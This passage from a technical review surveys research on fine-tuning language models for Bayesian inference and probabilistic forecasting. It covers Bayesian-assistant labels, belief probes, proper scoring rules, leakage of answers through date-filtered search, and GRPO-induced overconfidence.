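Training on Bayesian guesses, even though some were wrong, worked better than training on the true choices in every row of the table. The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task but different features, so success there shows only modest transfer. Web shopping is a harder test because it uses descriptions of real products and shoppers' preferences such as "machine washable". Nobody has a Bayesian program for it. Training on flights clearly improved performance on web shopping, although models trained directly on shopping did better, at 81 to 84%. But the advantage of Bayesian guesses over true choices shrank to 7 points for Llama and 3 for Qwen, so much of the improvement came from practice at learning from choices,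 regardless of which labels the model was trained on.

Results with real people were less clear. Qiu and colleagues had 500 participants state their preferences and then choose flights, and only about 60% of the choices matched the stated preferences. Compared with their results on simulated travellers, the Bayesian Assistant and the models trained on Bayesian guesses did worse, while the original models did better. The original models did well from the first round because most people like cheap flights, but they did not improve from round to round. The models trained on Bayesian guesses did improve, but they beat the originals only in some model families.

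Careless choices by travellers reduce the Bayesian Assistant's accuracy most. Its likelihood assumes that travellers never make mistakes, so a single mistake permanently rules out the traveller's true weights. When the researchers broke this assumption by making simulated travellers choose a worse flight 10 to 60% of the time, the Gemma model trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses was more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant itself.

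### Whether the training changed beliefs

A model could learn to recommend the right flights without estimating what the traveller wants. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models from the flight experiment, mainly Gemma, to check whether the models form such an estimate. They set four increasingly demanding requirements for a Bayesian decision maker.

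The model trained on Bayesian guesses made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant in 84% of cases, compared with 69% for the model trained on true choices. When they disagreed with the Bayesian Assistant, the first model gave the option the Assistant ranked last an average probability of 17%, and the second gave it 26%.

Tsvilodub and colleagues trained probes, simple formulas that try to read a belief, meaning a set of probabilities for what the traveller wants, from the numbers inside the network. They measured how far the result was from the Bayesian Assistant's belief, with 0 for a perfect match. A probe that treated all preferences as equally likely would score between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature. At the best layers, the probes scored 0.25 for the model trained on Bayesian guesses and 0.40 for the one trained on true choices. The probes found almost nothing in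 the original model.

A network can contain information that doesn't affect its output, so the researchers tested whether the model uses its beliefs by changing them and checking its recommendations. They took the 500 training conversations in which the Bayesian Assistant most strongly expected a particular preference, such as a liking for long flights, and averaged the model's internal states over them. They then mixed this average into the model's state during a new conversation. If the model uses its belief, its recommendation should change where the Bayesian Assistant's would and otherwise stay the same. A model that never changed its answer would score 0.5. The model trained on Bayesian guesses scored 0.77 and the one trained on true choices 0.52, while inserting random numbers had almost no effect. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the second model, because the researchers chose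 the layers and settings that worked best for the first.

Feeding the beliefs read from each model into the Bayesian Assistant's formula for choosing a flight raised agreement only from 0.84 to 0.86 for the model trained on Bayesian guesses, so that model was already making nearly full use of its beliefs. For the model trained on true choices, agreement rose from 0.69 to 0.78, which means this model held information about the traveller that it did not use.

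Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the first model's remaining errors come almost entirely from imperfect beliefs rather than from how it acts on them. They still do not consider it a genuine Bayesian decision maker, because the intervention worked only partially, and only when it covered many words and layers at once.

For Gemma, this is good evidence that training on answers changed the model's beliefs. The training conversations contained only recommendations and replies and never stated the traveller's preferences, yet the model developed an estimate of them that affects its recommendations. Such an estimate can also be used to answer other questions. Qiu and colleagues asked the models to rate the traveller's preferences from 1 to 5 and computed recommendations from the ratings. Training on Bayesian guesses raised the accuracy of those recommendations from 48% to 72% for Gemma and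 from 47% to 72% for Llama.

For Qwen it rose only from 34 to 36%, although Qwen's direct recommendations had improved by 31 points. Tsvilodub and colleagues' intervention also had almost no effect on Qwen. With Qwen's beliefs put into the explicit formula, the model trained on Bayesian guesses gained 7 points, about the same as the 6 points gained by the one trained on true choices. So "as Bayesian as its beliefs allow" does not describe Qwen well. Its answers got much better with little sign that it had acquired beliefs it could use elsewhere, and its accuracy alone could not have shown this.

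### Why the true choices taught less

In theory, training on travellers' true choices should be enough to teach a model to predict as Bayes' rule prescribes. Fine-tuning normally minimises the log loss, a proper scoring rule equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label. Suppose that after a certain conversation, 60% of the travellers who are still possible would take Flight 1 and 40% Flight 2. Over many copies of this conversation, a model that gives Flight 1 a probability of 60% has an average loss of 0.673, compared with 0.693 at 50% and 0.984 at 90%. The loss is lowest at 60%, the probability given by Bayes' rule, even though the training labels are only travellers' choices. *Everything Is Prediction* likewise describes ordinary next-word training as estimating Bayesian predictions under a proper scoring rule, but adds that real language models only partly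 pass tests of Bayesian consistency.

In practice, each training conversation is unique, because the features allow 3,993 different flights and therefore more than ten billion sets of three. Each round therefore has only one label. In the example, that label is Flight 2 for 40% of travellers, and in those cases the training pushes the model towards Flight 2. A label from the Bayesian Assistant depends only on the evidence, so it doesn't vary with the traveller. With 6,240 conversations in batches of 128 and a single pass, the training also adjusted the model's parameters only about 49 times, which left little opportunity for the noise in the labels to average out.

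Qiu and colleagues used Gemma to test two other explanations for why the Bayesian Assistant's labels helped more than true choices. The first was that wrong labels are useful in themselves because they stop a model from memorising. When they replaced 40% of the true choices with random wrong flights, accuracy was 45%, far below the 61% for true choices alone. The second was that the Assistant's prior, the probabilities it starts with, matched the way the researchers had drawn the travellers. Training reached 71% when the prior came from Gemma's own expectations and 66% when it was the opposite of those. Both results were below the 76% with the correct prior but still above the result for true choices.

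Both results are compatible with noise as the main explanation, and the first shows how much harm noisy labels do at this scale. However, Qiu and colleagues also found that training on more examples brought no significant improvement. If noise were the only cause, more true choices should have narrowed the gap, unless narrowing it takes vastly more of them.

A drawback of the Bayesian Assistant's labels is that they give only the chosen flight, not how close the decision was. A model that minimises its log loss on these labels should give that flight a probability of 100%, even where the posterior is 60 to 40. In theory, training on enough true choices would produce the 60%. In practice, both versions of Gemma gave their preferred flight similar probabilities, averaging 74% and 72%.

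### Training on whole posteriors

The obvious remedy is to use the probabilities themselves as labels. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) did this for a much wider range of questions. A probabilistic program is code that describes how hidden quantities produce visible results, such as how divers' skill and effort determine who wins a round. Given the results, software can compute the posterior for each diver's skill.

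Writing such programs by hand is slow, so Zhang and colleagues automated it:

1. A language model invents a scenario with a few results and four questions, such as where one diver would rank among 100 athletes.
2. A language model translates the scenario into a probabilistic program.
3. Software computes the posterior for each question, on a scale from 0 to 100.
4. The researchers fine-tune a smaller model to give each whole number on that scale its posterior probability.

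This produced 14,912 scenarios about sports, healthcare and other subjects, with 59,633 questions. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct on them and, for comparison, trained other copies on only the average of each posterior. The table shows some of Llama's results on tests that were not part of the training. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and Winogrande tests whether a model can identify the noun a pronoun refers to. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its share of right answers.

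| Measure | Original | Trained on averages | Trained on whole posteriors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.216 | 0.112 |
| Calibration error, Winogrande | 0.289 | 0.221 | 0.094 |
| Accuracy, MMLU | 60.0% | 59.5% | 61.2% |
| Accuracy, flight task | 37.8% | 36.8% | 39.3% |
| Log loss, flight task (lower is better) | 2.91 | 1.86 | 1.25 |

Whole posteriors worked better than averages on all of these measures, and the gain in calibration is large for a test unrelated to diving contests. The gains were limited on the flight task, where giving each of the three flights a probability of one third would produce a log loss of 1.10, which is better than 1.25. The training made Llama much less certain of its wrong recommendations but barely taught it to infer what a traveller wants.

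Zhang and colleagues also provide a test of the theory about noisy labels. They ran each program forwards and used a single random result as the label, instead of computing a posterior. This takes so little computation that they could make hundreds of times more examples. Llama's calibration and log loss were then about as good as with computed posteriors, or better, although its accuracy was lower. After a standard correction that rescales a model's confidence, computed posteriors gave better results on all three measures. So training on a very large number of single outcomes can provide most of the benefit of training on posteriors, as the theory predicts.

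The weak point of this method is that language models write the programs. In one printed example, Tariq and Leo win comfortably on a calm morning in a badminton-like tournament, then lose narrowly to Sarah and Maya in a howling wind after two matches in the sun. The question is how likely Tariq and Leo would be to win a rematch comfortably on a calm, cool morning, and the program's answer is 0 out of 100. Either the program is wrong or its scale is the reverse of the question's, and the label is misleading in both cases.

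Such labels also affect the evaluation, since accuracy on new scenarios is measured as agreement with more programs of the same kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the programs less than the untrained Llama did, which may be due as much to the programs as to Gemini. Human judgements provide a more independent comparison, and on sports scenarios their agreement with Llama's answers (R², where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.509 to 0.775. This is reassuring about the programs, although human judgements have biases too.

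### Better probabilities and better decisions

In the flight task, a model's belief can only be inferred from its recommendations. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) elicits beliefs and decisions separately. In one exercise, a model reads a description of the weather and estimates the probability of severe hail. In a separate conversation, it reads the same description and decides whether to issue a warning, given the penalty for a false alarm and for a missed storm. An expert-built probability model of hailstorms provides the correct posterior.

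Suppose the posterior probability of a storm is 40%, the loss from a false alarm is 3 and the loss from a missed storm is 7. The expected loss is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 with a warning and 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 without one. If a model doesn't warn, its expected loss is therefore 1.0 higher than if it had warned. This extra loss comes entirely from the model's belief if it put the probability at 20%, because not warning is the right decision given that estimate, and entirely from its decision if it correctly said 40% and still didn't warn.

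Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with different rewards. One was 1 − (stated probability − posterior)², so it compared the answer with the computed posterior and not with a later outcome. Another rewarded only good decisions. The table gives the change in loss for the hail exercise and for one about patients with respiratory symptoms, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible loss:

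| Reward for | Hail: loss from beliefs | Hail: total loss | Patients: loss from beliefs | Patients: total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate probabilities | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.079 | −0.025 |
| Good decisions | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.035 | −0.180 |
| Both, on separate examples | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.069 | −0.153 |

Training on probabilities greatly improved the model's probabilities but only slightly improved its decisions. Training on decisions did the reverse, which suggests that the model learned when to warn without learning how likely hail was. Training on probabilities helped decisions so little partly because the model made its decision without seeing its own estimate. When Sun and colleagues asked for the probability and then the decision in the same conversation, training on probabilities reduced the total loss in the hail exercise by 0.111 instead of 0.024.

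Qiu and colleagues had seen something similar when they trained Gemma only on the Bayesian Assistant's estimates of the preferences. Recommendations computed from Gemma's stated beliefs were right 79% of the time, but Gemma's own recommendations were right only 55% of the time. Training on both estimates and recommendations raised the accuracy of Gemma's own recommendations to 78%. A developer who wants a model to judge well and act on its judgement apparently has to train it for both.

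### What the researcher has to know

To compute a posterior, a researcher needs a complete list of hypotheses, a prior probability for each, and the likelihood of the evidence under each. In the flight task, the researchers knew all three because they invented the travellers. With real travellers, the likelihood was wrong because people don't always choose what they say they prefer. For web shopping, Qiu and colleagues could not construct a Bayesian Assistant because there are too many possible preferences to list.

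Even a carefully controlled exercise can leave the probability model unspecified. Before training anything, Sun and colleagues tested leading language models on tables of past cases, each with up to five yes/no features and an outcome. The language models had to estimate the probability of the outcome for a new case. The researchers had generated the data so that only the number of features present mattered, but the prompt did not mention this. A language model could just as reasonably look for past cases with exactly the same features as the new one. Recomputing the correct answers that way reduced the average loss with five features by 25%. For GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning effort, the loss fell from 0.021 to about zero. Its answers had not changed, and its apparent reasoning errors were mostly due to a different assumption about the data.

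The choice is wider outside such exercises. Domke (2025) observes in *Large Language Bayes* that many experts lack the time or training to write a formal Bayesian model of their problem. His method has a language model write many candidate models from an informal description, then takes a weighted average of their answers. This avoids relying on one arbitrary model, but the average still depends on which candidates the language model tends to write.

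The software start-up example has the same problem, since its posterior was 61% or 67% depending on the base rate chosen. A developer could train a model on either number, and the training would not show which was closer to the truth.

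## Realised outcomes as a training target

Records of which software companies survived could show whether 61% or 67% is closer to the truth, although each company's outcome is only a 0 or a 1.

### How a 0 or a 1 can teach a probability

Let Y be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Let q be the probability of the event given the forecaster's evidence, and p the probability the forecaster reports. The Brier score is (p − Y)², so its expected value is

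E[(p − Y)²] = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q). The other term, (p − q)², is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise, so the best report is q, although nobody observes q.

A score is strictly proper if its expected value is best only when the reported probability p equals the true probability q. Some natural scores, such as the absolute difference between p and the outcome Y, are not strictly proper. When q = 0.7, the expected difference is 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1. A model trained on that score would learn to report p = 1 for every event with q above 0.5.

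With the Brier score, each outcome pulls the forecast towards itself in proportion to the distance between them. If 70 of 100 similar companies survive and the model forecasts a 60% chance of survival for each, the survivors pull the forecast up by 70 × 0.4 = 28 and the closures pull it down by 30 × 0.6 = 18, so it rises. At 70%, both pulls equal 21 (70 × 0.3 and 30 × 0.7), so the forecast stays where it is.

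A single outcome can reward the worse forecast. If each new company has a 61% chance of surviving, a forecaster who says 70% outscores one who says 61% whenever a company survives. After 100 independent companies, the 70% forecaster still has about an 18% chance of being ahead. A good score is therefore weak evidence of a good forecast, and even weaker when the events are linked. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster who must answer many questions in 2023 about American politics in 2025 and considers the presidential election a toss-up. By picking a winner and answering every question on that assumption, the forecaster has an even chance of an excellent score. This gamble is much more likely to top a ranking than calibrated forecasts are.

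The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, which is the log loss with its sign reversed, so higher is better. It is also strictly proper, but it differs in how much it charges for errors about rare events. The table shows how much worse the expected score is than for an honest report:

| Right probability | Reported probability | Cost under the Brier score | Cost under the log score |
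|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.022 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |

Underestimating a rare disaster's probability tenfold barely worsens the Brier score, so the log score seems better suited to rare events. However, the log score is minus infinity if a model gives 0% to something that then happens, so developers have to limit it. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, prove that a common limit makes the score improper. If every probability below 0.1% counts as 0.1%, a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.05% chance gets a slightly better expected score by reporting 0% than by reporting 0.05%.

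The forecasting company Mantic reports in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* that training was more stable with the Brier score. But no score can make up for a lack of data. In a set of 5,000 questions about one-in-a-thousand events, only about five of the events will happen.

### Calibrated but uninformative

The Brier score depends on more than calibration. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts:

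Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error and resolution are computed from forecasts grouped by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the share of all events that happened, so it measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the overall share times one minus that share, and depends only on the questions.

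The 180 invented forecasts used earlier to illustrate calibration came from someone who was overconfident about likely events. Of all 180 events, 75 happened, or 41.7%. Here is that record next to two others for the same events:

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 0.014 | 0.060 | 0.243 | 0.197 |
| Same, but with 55% in place of 70% and 72% in place of 90% | 0 | 0.060 | 0.243 | 0.183 |
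| 41.7% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.243 | 0.243 |

The forecaster who always says 41.7% is calibrated but uninformative, like the forecaster in the coin game who sees neither toss. The overconfident forecaster scores much better.

Such a constant forecast can still score fairly well. Mantic tested models on questions from a 2025 tournament, using a rescaled log score on which always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. In the previous tournament, 18.8% of comparable questions had resolved "yes", and forecasting 18.8% every time would have scored 22.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored 38.6 before training. After training on about 10,000 questions with the Brier score as the reward, it scored 45.8, slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro. Reported improvements are therefore easier to interpret when the constant forecast's score is included for comparison.

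### The training loop

Nobody wants to wait five years for a start-up's label. Developers instead use events that have already happened but are too recent for the model to have read about. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in this way:

1. They freeze a collection of news articles at a cutoff date and generate a yes/no question about an event that should be settled later.
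2. Another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, reads later news and records whether the event happened. The researchers discard questions it cannot settle with high confidence.
3. Qwen3-32B sees only material from before the cutoff. It writes four separate answers, each consisting of some reasoning and a probability.
4. A program gives each answer its log score and subtracts the average of the four.
5. The update makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

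If the event happened and the four answers were 50, 60, 70 and 80%, their log scores would be −0.69, −0.51, −0.36 and −0.22, averaging −0.45. The update would favour the answers of 70 and 80%. On a similar question where the event did not happen, it would favour the low answers.

The 5,120 training questions had cutoffs between July 2024 and January 2025. The test questions had later ones. Turtel and colleagues generated 500 of these in the same way and took 293 from Metaculus, a forecasting website where people write the questions. Lower numbers are better throughout this table:

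| Model | Brier score, generated | Calibration error, generated | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.243 | 0.173 | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven answers | 0.248 | 0.186 | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.198 | 0.060 | 0.179 | 0.104 |

The original model did hardly better than always answering 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Training lowered its score by 27% on Metaculus and 19% on the generated questions, and the trained model outperformed a model seven times its size. Taking the median of seven answers removes much of the random variation between runs but barely improved the score, so the training did more than reduce noise.

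Calibration improved a great deal, but how much the model learned about individual events is less clear, because the comparison did not include a constant forecast. In the tournament before Mantic's test, 18.8% of events happened. If the same share of the Metaculus events in the test had happened, forecasting 18.8% every time would have scored 0.153, better than the trained model. The actual share may have been quite different.

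### Leaked answers

Training on past events teaches forecasting only if the evidence doesn't contain the answer. Otherwise the model gets its reward by looking up the answer. Many researchers try to prevent this with a search engine's date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on about 390 already-settled questions. At least one search result revealed the answer to 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

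Some of these pages had changed since their publication date. For a question about North Korean missile launches, asked in November 2021, Google returned a database from 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. Another page was an old article with a recent headline in its sidebar. El Lahib and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B different sets of pages for 93 questions. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that revealed the answer or strongly hinted at it, an improvement that a researcher unaware of the leaks would have mistaken for great forecasting skill.

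A question can also leak its own answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 on settled questions can deduce that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

Stricter methods reduce the problem. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), which trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, used an offline news archive and only articles published at least a month before the answer was known. *OracleProto* (2026) filtered search results and checked 10,000 of those that remained, and found that 1.37% still contained later facts. Repeating questions is a further risk, because a model that sees a question again after learning from its outcome can memorise what happened. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict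 the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) therefore showed their model each question only once, in chronological order.

The surest protection is to ask about events that have not happened yet. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters this way. Every evening they asked the models 500 questions about the next day and stored the forecasts, then collected the outcomes 24.5 hours later and used them to update the models. Over eight days, accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved.

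### Selected questions

Discarding live questions that have no known outcome yet can bias the training data. Han and colleagues discarded about 36% of their questions for this reason. Discarding them is harmless if the missing events are like the rest, but events that happen tend to make the news sooner than events that don't. Suppose 40 of 100 events happen, and sources promptly report all 40 but only 30 of the 60 that don't happen. The training data then contain 40 events and 30 non-events, so a model that learned from them perfectly would give an average probability of 57% instead of the correct 40%.

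Questions written from news reports after the fact have a similar bias. Paleka and colleagues found one about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Hardly anyone would ask this unless it had happened. In the dataset it came from, even weak classifiers could guess over 80% of the answers from such clues. *Curating the Future*, the later conference version of the work on open-ended forecasting, reports that training on uncurated generated questions made the models worse, while training on carefully selected ones made them better.

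How questions are selected can also make a test unusually hard. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to search for its own evidence, and kept only questions with a probability between 10% and 90% on the betting site Polymarket. Training reduced the calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. The trained model's Brier score was 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, and Afifi and colleagues present this as beating the frontier. Both models scored slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

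Finally, all outcomes come from a particular period. A model trained on half a year in which central banks kept cutting interest rates may learn to expect cuts. Most of these experiments test the model on the months right after the training data, when conditions have had little time to change, so they cannot show how well the model would perform after a crisis.

### Missing evidence and misreported probabilities

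A forecaster can miss the right probability by overlooking evidence or by drawing the wrong conclusion from the evidence it has. Ye and colleagues separate the two. They compare three probabilities:

- the best forecast given everything in the news archive on that date,
- the best forecast given only what the model found there,
- the forecast the model reported.

The information gap is the distance between the right probability and the probability justified by what the model has read. The reporting gap is the distance between that justified probability and the one the model reports. With the Brier score, the expected squared gaps add up to the total avoidable error. For example, a model may have read enough about a planned merger to justify 70% but missed an article. In half of such cases the article would raise the right probability to 90%, and in the other half it would lower it to 50%.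 Either way, the squared information gap is 0.2² = 0.04. If the model reports 85%, the squared reporting gap is 0.15² = 0.0225. The total is 0.0625, which is also the average of (0.90 − 0.85)² and (0.50 − 0.85)².

Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to research each forecast itself by searching an archive of dated news articles, reading them and running calculations. The training set had 1,028 events from Polymarket, with forecast dates from August 2025 to February 2026, all after the model's release. The model forecast most events on several dates, which made 3,965 forecasting tasks in total. An event's outcome is the same for every forecast date, but the available evidence changes, so the model can learn to give 40% in one situation and 80% in another from the same kind of label.

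Many questions had more than two possible answers. The Brier score here adds up the squared errors for all of them, so it runs from 0 to 2. The tests used events from March to May 2026:

| Model | Brier score, Forecast-Dojo | Most likely answer correct | Brier score, FutureX | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.731 | 41.6% | 0.612 | 51.3% |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% | 0.540 | 53.2% |
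| Trained on several dates | 0.626 | 50.5% | 0.528 | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 50.0% | 0.497 | 58.9% |

Giving every option the same probability scores 0.771 on Forecast-Dojo, so this model learned more than the calibration of a constant forecast. The advantage of training on several dates was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, at 0.072, and fell to 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

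To find out where the improvement came from, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the original and the trained model had found. They then had each model forecast from each set, without any further searching. These are the Brier scores on Forecast-Dojo:

| Forecaster | No articles | Original model's articles | Trained model's articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
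| Trained model | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Swapping in the trained model's articles improved the score by about 0.015, while swapping in the trained model as forecaster improved it by about 0.06. Roughly four fifths of the gain therefore came from better use of the evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra also did slightly better with the trained model's articles, so they were more useful in general, not just to the model that picked them.

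"Reporting" here covers every mistake made between the articles and the final number, including both misunderstanding an article and stating a probability that is too extreme. But the first column suggests that overconfidence was part of the problem, because without any articles the original model did worse than it would have by assigning equal probabilities.

### How an algorithm can undo a proper score

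A strictly proper score makes the right probability the best report, but the training algorithm can change the score before using it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method of reinforcement learning, does this in its standard form. It has the model write a group of answers to the same question and turns each reward into

(reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε),

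where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Subtracting the average is harmless, because on average it leaves the direction of the update unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation is not. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed that it makes models overconfident about events whose outcomes are uncertain.

Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation can bias forecasts because all the answers in a group share the same outcome. Take an event with a true probability of 70%, a Brier reward, and a model whose answers all lie close to 0.7. Answers of 0.69 and 0.71 differ in reward by 0.012 if the event happens and by 0.028 if it doesn't. Over 100 such events, about 70 push the forecast up and 30 push it down, and these balance only because each downward push is 0.7 / 0.3 times as strong. Dividing by the standard deviation makes every push equally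 strong, so the forecast rises above 0.7.

Ye and colleagues derive the probability towards which such an update pushes the model. Each outcome's true probability is divided by the spread of rewards under that outcome, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Near 0.7, the spreads are in the ratio 0.6 to 1.4, so the target is

(0.7 / 0.6) / (0.7 / 0.6 + 0.3 / 1.4) ≈ 0.845.

The target then moves as the model approaches it. Once the answers cluster around 0.845, the spreads are even more unequal and the target rises to about 0.93, then 0.97, and so on towards 1. For an event with a true probability below 50%, the same process moves the target towards 0.

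This calculation assumes a large group, answers close enough together that the reward is almost linear between them, and an ε much smaller than the spread of the rewards. The distortion depends on these conditions, and in simulations by Bereket and Leskovec it nearly vanished when the answers were spread evenly between 1 and 99%. With more than two possible outcomes, the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability from one option to another.

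The remedy is to leave out the division. Bereket and Leskovec first tried this on a toy model with known probabilities, where the calibration error was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing the activity of a gene would strongly affect a cell. Turtel and colleagues made the same comparison in their 2025 experiment on Polymarket questions, and Ye and colleagues made it with GLM-4.5-Air and a log-score reward:

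| Model | Measure | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | calibration error | 0.292 | 0.036 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | forecasts in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale | 39.3% | 7.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Brier score (0 to 2) | 0.779 | 0.687 |

For GLM-4.5-Air, training with the division gave a worse score than no training (0.731). Accuracy was nearly the same with and without the division in both the gene experiment and Ye and colleagues' comparison, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the damage. In Qwen3-4B, groups of just four answers were enough to cause the damage.

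Leaving out the division sometimes made the 14-billion-parameter model switch between English and Chinese or write gibberish, and Turtel and colleagues had to add penalties for this when they trained on more data. Mantic and *Future-as-Label* also left the division out.

Good calibration in the gene experiment also depends on the mix of genes tested. Strong effects are rare, but Bereket and Leskovec selected equal numbers of genes with and without a strong effect. If only 2% of genes had a strong effect, a 50% forecast that was right for their data would correspond to a 2% probability in the laboratory.

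### Good scores from poor reasoning

A model that reported the right probability for every question would automatically be coherent, but real training does not produce such a model. *OpenForecaster*, a post about the models trained on open-ended questions, measures incoherence by the profit a trader could guarantee from it. Training on outcomes cut this profit by 75% for violations of the conjunction rule, but raised it by 46% for violations of the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to one. Over all the rules tested, the profit fell by 15%. Like ordinary fine-tuning, this training scores each answer separately.

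The reward depends only on the final number in a forecast, but the update makes the whole answer more or less likely, including every step of the reasoning. Training therefore reinforces bad reasoning if it happens to end in a good number.

Afifi and colleagues give an example of their trained model's output. The question, with a forecast date of 11 June 2026, was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The model considered in its reasoning what Trump would do if he won the 2024 election. It listed his withdrawal from the nuclear agreement and the strained relations between the countries as evidence for a meeting, and reported finding no evidence against one. It still lowered its estimate as it reasoned, and its final answer was 20%. No meeting took place, so the answer received a good Brier score of 0.04.

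This was a test question, so the model did not learn from it, but the reward in training works the same way. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that a coherent written argument may not be the one that produced the forecast. Bereket and Leskovec caution that their model's calibrated predictions do not necessarily reflect rigorous reasoning about uncertainty. A reader deciding whether to trust a forecast may therefore learn more from the model's record on similar questions than from its explanation.

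## Trend-chasing forecasts trained on both kinds of target

Most researchers train a model on either computed answers or realised outcomes, so it is hard to compare the two. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used both kinds of target to correct extrapolation bias in the same open model, Qwen3-32B. In their first experiment, the target was a forecast computed from a known random process. In the second, it was the return a share later earned.

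Training removed most of the measured bias in both experiments. But the paper's tables show that the trained model's forecasts were still not rational, and that some got worse.

### Trend-chasing in people and models

People who forecast share prices tend to expect recent winners to keep winning. The website Forcerank ran weekly contests in which people ranked ten shares by how well they expected each to do over the next week. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the same task for nearly 1,300 past contests. They showed it each share's returns over the previous twelve weeks, but no company names.

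If one share had gained ten percentage points more than another in the last week, people ranked it 1.3 places higher on average, and GPT-4o ranked it 3.9 places higher. Last week's gain hardly predicted the next week's return, and gains from two to four weeks earlier tended to reverse. The comparison with people is rough because people could also read the news. GPT-4o also chased trends when it saw price charts instead of numbers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet weighted the past returns of the whole market much as GPT-4o did. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found the same pattern in a simulated market, where AI agents forecast further price rises after a rise, even though the asset's underlying value never changed.

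### A process with a known answer

Nobody knows what the right forecast for a real share was at the time. Economists therefore also study extrapolation with artificial series, in which each value depends on the one before:

x(t) = ρ × x(t−1) + noise.

The noise averages zero and has a standard deviation of 20. The persistence, ρ, sets how much of each value carries over to the next. The rational forecast is the expected value given the past, which is ρ × x(t) for the next value and ρ² × x(t) for the one after. If the latest value, x(t), is 50 and ρ is 0.6, the rational forecasts are 30 and 18. If ρ is 0, the past is irrelevant and both forecasts are 0. If ρ is 1, the series has no level to return to and both forecasts are 50.

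In *Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2021), 207 people forecast such series for money. Each person saw a graph of 40 past values and then forecast the next two values in each of 40 rounds. The researchers measured how strongly the forecasts rose with the latest value, which gives the persistence that people implicitly assumed. When the true persistence was 0.6, people forecast as if it were 0.85, so after a value of 50 they would forecast about 42 instead of 30. When it was 0, they forecast as if it were 0.45, and they were about right only when it was 1.

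People did not know ρ, but this hardly affects the comparison, because Afrouzi and colleagues found that a standard statistical estimate from the past values gives nearly the same forecasts as the true ρ. Telling students at MIT the form of the equation didn't help them, but drawing a red line at zero on the graph reduced the overreaction, and so did making people click on the value from ten rounds earlier. These results fit the researchers' explanation that people judge the long-run average partly by the latest value because it comes to mind first.

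In the chart experiment by Bini and colleagues, telling language models the form of the equation made the large models' one-step forecasts, which had been about right, worse and more like people's.

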